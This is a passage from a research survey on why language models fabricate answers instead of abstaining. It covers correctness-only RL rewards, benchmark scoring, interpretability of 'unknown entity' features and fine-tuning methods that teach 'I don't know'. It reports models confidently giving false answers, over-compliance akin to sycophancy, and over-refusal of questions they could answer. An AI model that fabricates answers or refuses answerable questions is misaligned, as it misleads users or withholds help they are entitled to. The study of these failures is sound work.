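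Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average score is 0.125. The correct answer is 0.875 above the average, and each of the other seven responses is 0.125 below it. These differences sum to +0.375 for the five answers and −0.375 for the three abstentions. Training discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer, but the lucky guess makes it favor answering overall.

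Bottman and Oblomkov derive the average size of this push. For a correctness-only reward it comes to

push towards answering = (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × p

where n is the number of responses in the group, h is the probability that the model answers at all, and p is the chance that an answer is right. The push is positive whenever p is above zero, but it can be very small. If a model guesses a stranger's birthday eight times, at least one guess will be right in only about 2% of groups. In the rest, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Most of the pressure must therefore come from questions the model can sometimes answer, and fabrication about complete unknowns depends on the habit spreading from those.

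The push also disappears as h approaches 1, because there are no abstentions left to discourage. Changing the reward to favor abstention may then come too late, since the model no longer produces abstentions that training could reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on grade-school mathematics with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that solved about 70% of the training problems when it answered. At that accuracy, answering is worthwhile on average as long as the penalty is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. No run with a lighter penalty ended with the model giving up on answering. The model also kept answering in one run with a penalty of about 3, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. With a penalty of about 9 (calculated from the ratios in the paper), it ended up answering at most 3% of new problems. The trained model seems to follow the rule roughly, but according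 to its average chance of success rather than its chance on each problem. An ideal model facing a penalty of 9 would still answer every problem it was more than 90% sure of.

### Abstention before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included the option to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But all the problems in the standard training set had answers, so that reply was never rewarded.

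They then tested the models on questions whose answers can't be determined. Some were mathematics problems with a key fact removed, and others asked things such as where all aliens are located. After training, all four models refused less often on all three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the other refusal rates fell to zero or close to it.

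The paper reports that training could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%, but this is a relative figure. Before training, the models declined no more than about 20% of the unanswerable questions on average, so most of the failure to abstain existed before training. Shi and colleagues also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so a reply that explained what was missing did not count.

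*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of abstention that includes caveats and requests for more information. The benchmark has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and provides the prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. In tests of these copies, SFT and then preference training increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and other checkable tasks, reduced it, and the same happened in a larger version of the model. The opposite effects in this case are evidence against treating preference training and correctness-based rewards as a single pressure towards confident answers.

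The benchmark's best-known result is less direct evidence about correctness-only rewards. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were made from. But developers trained both by SFT on reasoning text from other models, not with a correctness-only reward. They may have learned to answer by imitating a model that such a reward had shaped. Their reasoning often included doubts before a definite final answer. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse.

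Other evidence also suggests that the reward isn't the only cause. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made models more likely to invent tool use when no suitable tool was available. Invented tool use also increased when a prompt switched a model into reasoning mode, with no further training.

### Counting right and wrong answers

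All these tests use questions that nobody could answer from the information given, so they test whether a model notices a gap in the question rather than in its own knowledge. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, test capability misalignment more directly. They trained two chat models on 19,200 factual questions with a correctness-only reward, and counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after this training. They also fine-tuned copies of the models on the correct answers to the same kind of question. The table gives percentages of all test questions, with arrows from before to after the reinforcement learning.

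| Model and test | Abstentions | Correct | Wrong | Wrong after SFT instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 32.5 → 0 | 23.0 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 63.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 17.0 → 0 | 49.7 → 64.2 | 33.3 → 35.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedicine | 21.8 → 0 | 43.2 → 60.7 | 35.0 → 39.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 0.9 → 0 | 88.0 → 87.6 | 11.1 → 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 6.0 → 0 | 38.7 → 56.3 | 55.3 → 43.7 | 60.0 |
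| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 1.3 → 0 | 71.6 → 76.8 | 27.1 → 23.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedicine | 0.3 → 0 | 55.8 → 66.0 | 43.9 → 34.0 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 0.3 → 0 | 81.7 → 82.4 | 18.0 → 17.6 | 22.4 |

The reward eliminated abstention everywhere, as the theory predicts. Its effect on wrong answers depended on the model. Qwen, which had often abstained before training, gave more wrong answers afterwards on every test. Llama had rarely abstained, so its wrong answers fell as its accuracy improved.

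When Qwen answered a question from Natural Questions, it was wrong about 66% of the time before training and 63% afterwards. It gave more false answers in total because it had stopped declining to answer. On trivia and biomedicine, most of the drop in abstentions was matched by a rise in correct answers, so the original model had probably been declining questions it could answer, unless the training made it better at recalling facts.

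SFT also eliminated abstention, and in all eight comparisons it produced more wrong answers than either the correctness-only reward or no further training. Both methods teach a model to answer every question, but reinforcement learning starts from answers the model can already produce and makes the correct ones more likely. An SFT demonstration may require an answer the model doesn't know.

This may help explain why broader comparisons conflict. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes 12 pairs of systems. All four that combined SFT with reinforcement learning improved on both sets of factual questions, while all three that used reinforcement learning alone did worse on trivia. But the data, rewards and optimisation methods varied together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026)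 cites a study by Li and Ng that found more hallucination after reinforcement learning even when SFT came first.

Confidence can also rise. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to over 0.98, and its calibration worsened even though its accuracy improved. This rise in confidence is the sharpening of probabilities expected from the 60–40 example.

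### False statements in the reasoning

Rewarding a model's final answer also reinforces whatever the model wrote before it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after considering and rejecting the idea that the mountain is in Arizona. The answer earns a full point, so training makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

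Researchers trained six open models with a reward for correct final answers and collected false statements from the reasoning behind those answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model chose the false option before and after the reward. The rate rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions the models hadn't trained on. It rose just as much when the model had retracted the statement.

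The effect was larger for hard questions. This may be because each response's reward is compared with its group's average. A correct response scores 0.875 above the average when it is the only correct one of eight, but only 0.125 above when seven are correct. Training therefore strongly reinforces the one correct response to a hard question, including any falsehoods in its reasoning.

When Atmakuru and Goyal added the option "None of the above", the models chose it 7.2 points less often after the false statement had earned a reward. They found no consistent change for the statements from other questions, so the models seem to have learned particular falsehoods rather than become less willing to abstain in general. These falsehoods are additions by alignment training in the strict sense, since the model invents a claim and training then teaches it that claim. They are more like learned errors,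 such as the belief that Edison invented the light bulb, than fresh guesses. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false option on a test doesn't mean a model would state it unprompted, although the models also became more likely to generate the rewarded statements.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Correctness-only scoring can also affect models through developers' choices. Developers who compare training data, methods and finished models by accuracy will tend to keep whatever produces more guessing, even if no training run includes an abstention.

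In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to find out how common such scoring is. The benchmarks included the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem should get 3 or 4, while a fair one with factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so a partly fabricated answer could still outscore an abstention.

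The survey covers the most prominent benchmarks, not a random sample, and the incentive to guess matters more for some of them than for others. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question has to guess if there is no "I don't know" option, and it could learn to do this on tests without also doing it in conversation. Questions that ask for a fact in the model's own words are a better test.

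SimpleQA is a benchmark of this kind. Kalai and colleagues used its 4,326 questions to compare two OpenAI models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it answered an additional 60.6% of the questions, gaining only about one correct answer for every 13 extra attempts. Even a small penalty L for each wrong answer, anything above about 0.08, would put GPT-5-mini ahead. At L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2. An earlier run that OpenAI published showed the same pattern. GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%, while o4-mini had an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75%.

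GPT-5-mini scored lower even though it could answer about as many questions correctly as o4-mini. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, it answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

The same conflict arises with methods for reducing fabrication. Kalai and colleagues tested one such method on GPT-5 and three other models, having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Based on their scores, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method every time.

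### Whether selection shapes models

A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights, and OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Training can also closely resemble benchmark scoring. Shi and colleagues trained their models on past mathematics competition problems, a common source of benchmark questions, and rewarded them by the same rule as an accuracy benchmark.

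Where selection and training are separate, selection probably has a much weaker effect. Reinforcement learning can act on thousands of individual responses, while developers choose among far fewer candidate models and can also take error rates into account. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that test did not decide the release. The comparison shows which model would rank higher on accuracy, but it can't show that such rankings caused o4-mini to guess.

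Internal development records could provide better evidence. They would need to show the accuracy and abstention rate of every candidate, including the rejected ones, and whether developers repeatedly passed over a more cautious model because it scored slightly lower. Researchers could also test the process experimentally by training a varied set of small models, keeping the most accurate one, using its data and methods as the starting point for the next set, and repeating this for several rounds. A parallel series would differ only in choosing the best model by a score that penalises wrong answers. If models in the accuracy series fabricated more on new questions, selection alone would have caused the difference.

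## What happens inside the model when it answers or declines

A model that has stopped answering "I don't know" may have lost the information that it doesn't know the answer, or it may still have that information but not use it when responding. The output looks the same in both cases. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model can learn to predict whether it will answer a trivia question correctly. Since 2024, other researchers have looked inside the network for a signal of whether the model knows an answer, and have found versions of it in several families of models. This signal seems to track how familiar the model is with a subject better than whether it knows the specific fact.

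### How researchers read and alter activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for each token. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to properties of the text, such as its sentiment. Researchers can find these directions by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activation. They can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They call these learned directions features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active.

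A probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the activation while the model is running, which they call steering:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If either change alters the model's answer, and random directions of the same size don't, the feature has a causal effect on the answer.

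### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for features that were active on one group and not the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the unknown-name feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

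These features came from autoencoders that Google had trained on the base model, but they also affected the chat model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer than usual. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also large, adding a vector about twice the size of the activation.

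Google's fine-tuning data for Gemma 2 included examples of declining. The results suggest that such examples can teach a model to decline in response to a signal of unfamiliarity it already developed in pretraining, so they don't have to teach it which names are unfamiliar. This may be why "I don't know" demonstrations carried over to new unfamiliar questions in Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment.

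The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) copy facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar to the model. Dang and colleagues saw a similar drop in attention after fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar people. Such training might work partly by making the model treat familiar names as unfamiliar, but neither study tested this.

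Even when a model answers, its internal state contains some information about whether the answer is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied the questions that Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, did not decline. They found a feature, active before the answer began, that separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Declining by default in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked the same question by a user in the chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

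In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. Features that respond to any chat prompt and features for unfamiliar names both activate this group. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to reply "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by steering. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

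The same mechanism can explain some fabrications. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, although the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

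A model that can decline to answer can still make this error, because the mechanism that controls declining responds to the name in the question. If the name is familiar, the model answers whether or not it has the particular fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly argues that internal states reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge more than whether its answer is true. The mechanism therefore offers little protection when a model knows a subject only slightly, as it does with many real people.

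The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the connections in a more interpretable substitute network that reproduces the original imperfectly, and they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Steering needed high strengths, and contrary to prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question.

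### Signals that are too weak or too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, they compared its scores for the possible openings:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. It was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 9B to 41% in Gemma 4B.

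The researchers then identified the attention heads and feed-forward layers that most affected the margin, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that favour abstaining, which often fail to overturn the preference for answering. Multiplying the output of the abstaining parts by as much as 1,000 hardly changed how often the models answered unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used the activations of all these parts made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, so the models had useful information that they lost when combining the parts' outputs.

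Nguyen and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that fabrication is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. An AUROC of 0.81 shows that the signal is present on average, but it may have been absent for some of the questions the models wrongly answered. Their questions, like those in AbstentionBench, were also unanswerable for anyone, so they don't isolate gaps in what the model has learned.

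This order of events seems to differ from Claude's, where declining is the default and familiarity has to suppress it. The models had different training, and the researchers used different methods and questions, so each account may be right about the models it describes.

Strengthening the signal can also make a model decline questions about real subjects. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether the subject was real, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented *Starlight Reverie*. They used these pairs to calculate a direction for missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. Adding it in some middle layers made the model abstain more on both invented and real subjects. The direction overlapped with those for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and steering along one affected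 abstention for the other reasons. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it abstain less when it lacks knowledge, though Itai and colleagues did no training to test this.

### Neurons that predict fabrication

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that distinguish wrong answers from right ones. For each of six models, they asked every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They then trained a classifier to use as few neurons as possible, and it selected less than 0.1% of the model's neurons. They called the ones associated with wrong answers H-neurons and compared how accurately these and an equal number of random neurons predicted whether an answer was wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

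| Model | Trivia, random | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented subjects, random | Invented subjects, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

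H-neurons predicted errors on trivia in every model. On questions about invented things, such as a non-existent medicine, they predicted errors very well in four models but worse than chance in Llama-3.1-8B.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises (such as cats having feathers), follow misleading passages, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers infer that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, and that fabrication is one form of it. If so, fabrication and sycophancy may be more closely related than the distinction between capability and belief misalignment implies. But these tests measured compliance, and only the false-premise test comes close to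 measuring fabrication from lack of knowledge.

The H-neurons seem to form during pretraining. Classifiers fitted to the aligned models also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and in most models alignment training had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This supports the view that fabrication is largely inherited from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about abstention, because Gao and colleagues left abstentions out of the data they used to find the neurons. Training can also change a neuron's effect without changing its weights, by altering the layers around it.

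Later tests have given more support to the claim that certain neurons predict errors than to the claim that they cause them. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found predictive neurons in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97. However, they counted refusals as wrong answers, so their classifier may partly have detected refusals. Silencing the neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small but statistically significant drop. If the neurons caused errors, silencing them would be expected to raise accuracy. Of the 22 neurons selected across three tests of Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, so many other sets might have predicted errors about as well.

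Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect hallucination in six fields, using five models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the network. But their fields included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, where a wrong answer isn't a fabrication in the usual sense. Gao's and Cavus's groups each found that such classifiers did transfer between trivia and biomedicine, which both test factual recall.

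### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) show in *Inside-Out* that a model often knows a fact even when it answers wrongly, although a wrong answer has so far counted as a sign that it doesn't. They pair each right answer with each wrong one and define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe of its activations. If the probe ranks the answers better than the output probabilities do, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

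One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
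| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The model would usually answer "BMW", although its activations contain enough information to put both correct answers first.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the researchers had to supply the correct answer in these cases. They tested only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

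In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied a similar distinction to 13 models, including the largest commercial ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. They count it as known if the model can usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

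GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the tested facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, attribute such gains partly to the model writing down related facts, which help it recall the right one. The largest models had encoded little-known facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 percentage points. These figures depend on requiring four correct answers and on using facts from a source that developers almost certainly include in pretraining. They don't mean that the models have stored 95% of all facts.

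Fine-tuning can also stop a model from stating facts it still knows. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of them. Some of the forgetting that researchers measure after SFT may be this kind of failure.

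The knowledge boundary therefore depends on how one tests for it. Some of the facts counted as Unknown in the earlier fine-tuning experiments may have been stored in the model, which couldn't retrieve them when tested. A demonstration that gives such a fact as the answer might teach the model to retrieve it rather than to guess. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" would match what the model can produce at that moment, but could also teach it to abstain on a question it could have answered after some reasoning.

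## Teaching abstention with training examples

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, but developers first have to decide which questions it should decline. They usually do this by asking the model each training question, comparing its answers with the correct one, and sorting the questions into known and unknown. Some researchers then replace the answers to unknown questions with an admission of ignorance. Others remove unknown facts from longer responses, or keep the responses and change the loss.

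The outcome depends heavily on the test used to label questions as known or unknown to the model. A stricter test labels more questions as unknown, so the model learns to decline more questions that it could have answered.

### Replacing answers with "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest test of whether a model knows an answer. The model answers each training question once, and the question counts as known if the answer is right. The main method keeps the correct answer in every training response and adds "I am sure" for known questions or "I am unsure" for unknown ones. This teaches the model to hedge but still trains it on answers it doesn't know. A variant replaces the answer to each unknown question with a phrase such as "It is not known".

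They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with this variant on factual questions from 15 subject areas. The table compares the resulting model with one trained by ordinary SFT, which answered every question. The figures are percentages of all questions, calculated from the paper's accuracies and answer rates.

| Test questions | Right, ordinary SFT | Wrong, ordinary SFT | Right, variant | Wrong, variant | Declined, variant |
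|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject areas | 64 | 36 | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| 16 new subject areas | 43 | 57 | 20 | 9 | 72 |

Wrong answers fell by more than four-fifths in both cases, but the model also gave far fewer right ones.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, asked Llama-2-13B-Chat each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. Their basic method counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. It trains the model to give one of its own right answers to known questions and to apologize instead of answering the rest. A second method adds a statement of confidence to the answers to known questions, based on how many of the ten were right. A third keeps all ten responses as separate training examples but replaces the wrong ones with an apology. A question the model got right nine times then appears nine times with a right answer and once with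 an apology.

They measured over-refusal as the share of questions that the original model had answered correctly and the new one declined. They also measured how often the new model declined questions that neither version answered correctly. The table gives both percentages for new trivia questions and for a set of Google queries not used in training.

| Method | Declined when unable to answer, trivia | Over-refusal, trivia | Declined when unable to answer, Google queries | Over-refusal, Google queries |
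|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| Basic | 47.7 | 9.9 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| With confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 51.1 | 13.6 |
| All ten responses | 67.7 | 15.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

On trivia, the basic method produced more appropriate abstention and less over-refusal than the prompt. Most further gains in appropriate abstention came with more over-refusal.

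The study also includes a model fine-tuned on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, about a quarter of which the original model was unlikely to know. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered perfectly, this model's accuracy fell to 87.7%, while the models trained to abstain kept about 96%. Replacing unknown answers with abstentions therefore also helped the models retain facts they already knew, as in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

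*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) set a much stricter test for Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting a trivia question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right. By this test, the model knew 45% of the test questions. After SFT on these labels, only 6% of its responses were wrong answers, but it declined about 43% of the questions it knew, or 19.2% of all questions.

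They then tried preference training. They fine-tuned a model on half of the data, sampled its responses to the other half, and built preference pairs for DPO. On known questions, a right answer was preferred to "I don't know". On unknown questions, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer. Right answers rose from 28.6% of all questions after SFT to 39.3% after DPO, while appropriate abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. Preference pairs that reward appropriate abstention can still make a model abstain less overall, because they also penalise it for declining questions it can answer. On Natural Questions, right answers and appropriate abstentions together made up 66.5% of responses after DPO, compared with 69.9% after SFT alone.

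### What counts as known

A question that a model gets right seven times in ten is known under Yang and colleagues' basic rule, which requires at least one correct answer, but unknown under Cheng and colleagues' rule, which requires all ten to be correct. To have an even chance of meeting the requirement, a model needs about a 7% chance of being right each time under the first rule and about a 93% chance under the second (0.93^10 ≈ 0.5).

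These percentages work like confidence thresholds. When abstaining scores zero, a threshold of 93% suits an application where a wrong answer does about 14 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a threshold of 7% suits one where it does about 0.07 times as much. Researchers who choose a rule for sorting questions therefore also choose how harmful they consider an error, though they rarely present it that way.

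The rule also determines what counts as over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues count a refusal as appropriate even when the model gets the question right nine times in ten. A looser rule would probably have raised their model's over-refusal rate above the 43% they found.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a test that doesn't require correct answers. They sampled ten answers per question and calculated

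uncertainty = −sum over distinct answers of (share of that answer × ln of that share)

Ten identical answers give an uncertainty of 0, and ten different ones give about 2.3. This variant marks the more uncertain half of the questions as "unsure". It was usually better than the original method at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But a model that always gives the same false answer also gets an uncertainty of 0, and half of the questions are marked as unsure no matter how many the model can answer correctly.

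*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated sampling to give each training example a graded knowledge score. It uses the score to adjust how strongly the model learns from that example, and also encourages explicit "I don't know" responses.

Labels made for one model can work poorly for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on labels made for Mistral-7B, the share of all questions that it could answer but declined to rose from 19.2% to 27.7%. With labels made for Baichuan2-7B, it rose to 36.4%. These results don't isolate the effect of mismatched knowledge, because the borrowed datasets also contained many "I don't know" responses, which would make any model abstain more often. Kang and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned "I don't know" answers provides clearer evidence because it kept the number of abstentions the same.

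Every test of this kind measures a model's knowledge by its behaviour, a method Yang and colleagues acknowledge is far from perfect. For example, a test that requires a direct answer will miss facts that the model recalls only after reasoning.

### New topics and invented subjects

A model could learn to abstain on particular topics rather than in response to its own lack of knowledge. The evidence suggests that it learns some of both. Zhang and colleagues report how often the original LLaMA-7B was right on the questions that the variant chose to answer. This means the variant declined about 16% of the questions the original had answered correctly in the training subjects, and about 49% in the new ones. For LLaMA-13B, the figures were 17% and 40%. Abstention transferred to new subjects, but it became much less accurate.

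Questions about invented subjects seem to be an easier case. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model declined 98% of questions about artificial entities, but prompting alone had already produced a rate of 92%. Models trained with the main version of R-Tuning declined between 87% and 99% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from these tests, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

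### Keeping longer responses within the model's knowledge

A biography may contain 30 facts, and the model may be able to state 20 of them correctly. Replacing the whole response with "I don't know" would discard those 20, so researchers working on longer responses try to train the model on text that contains only facts it can already state correctly.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first showed in *FLAME* that more accurate training text can make a model less accurate. They had the base model Llama 2 7B write one set of biographies from memory and another with retrieved documents. On average, 39% of the facts were correct without the documents and 55% with them. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was slightly less accurate, with 36% of its facts correct compared with 38% for the other copy.

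The difference was much larger in preference training. When the model wrote the preferred biographies with documents and the rejected ones without them, accuracy fell to 23.5%. When it wrote both without documents and a fact-checker chose between them, accuracy was 41.6%. The first setup repeats the imitation problem in preference data, because the preferred biographies contained details that the model could get only from the documents.

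FLAME therefore has the base model write its own training responses for requests that need facts. A classifier first identifies these requests. The others, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human responses. For each request that needs facts, FLAME gives the base model five similar requests with human responses as examples, and the model then writes ten responses. The table shows average facts per biography for Llama 2 70B.

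| Model | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT on human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT with FLAME | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the number of wrong facts, partly because the responses were longer. FLAME produced 7.3 fewer wrong facts per biography, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones. Standard preference training after ordinary SFT raised the number of wrong facts further, to 35.0, because its reward favoured long and detailed responses. The full FLAME method added preference pairs chosen for accuracy and ended at 28.5 wrong facts and 25.9 correct ones, without making the model worse at following instructions.

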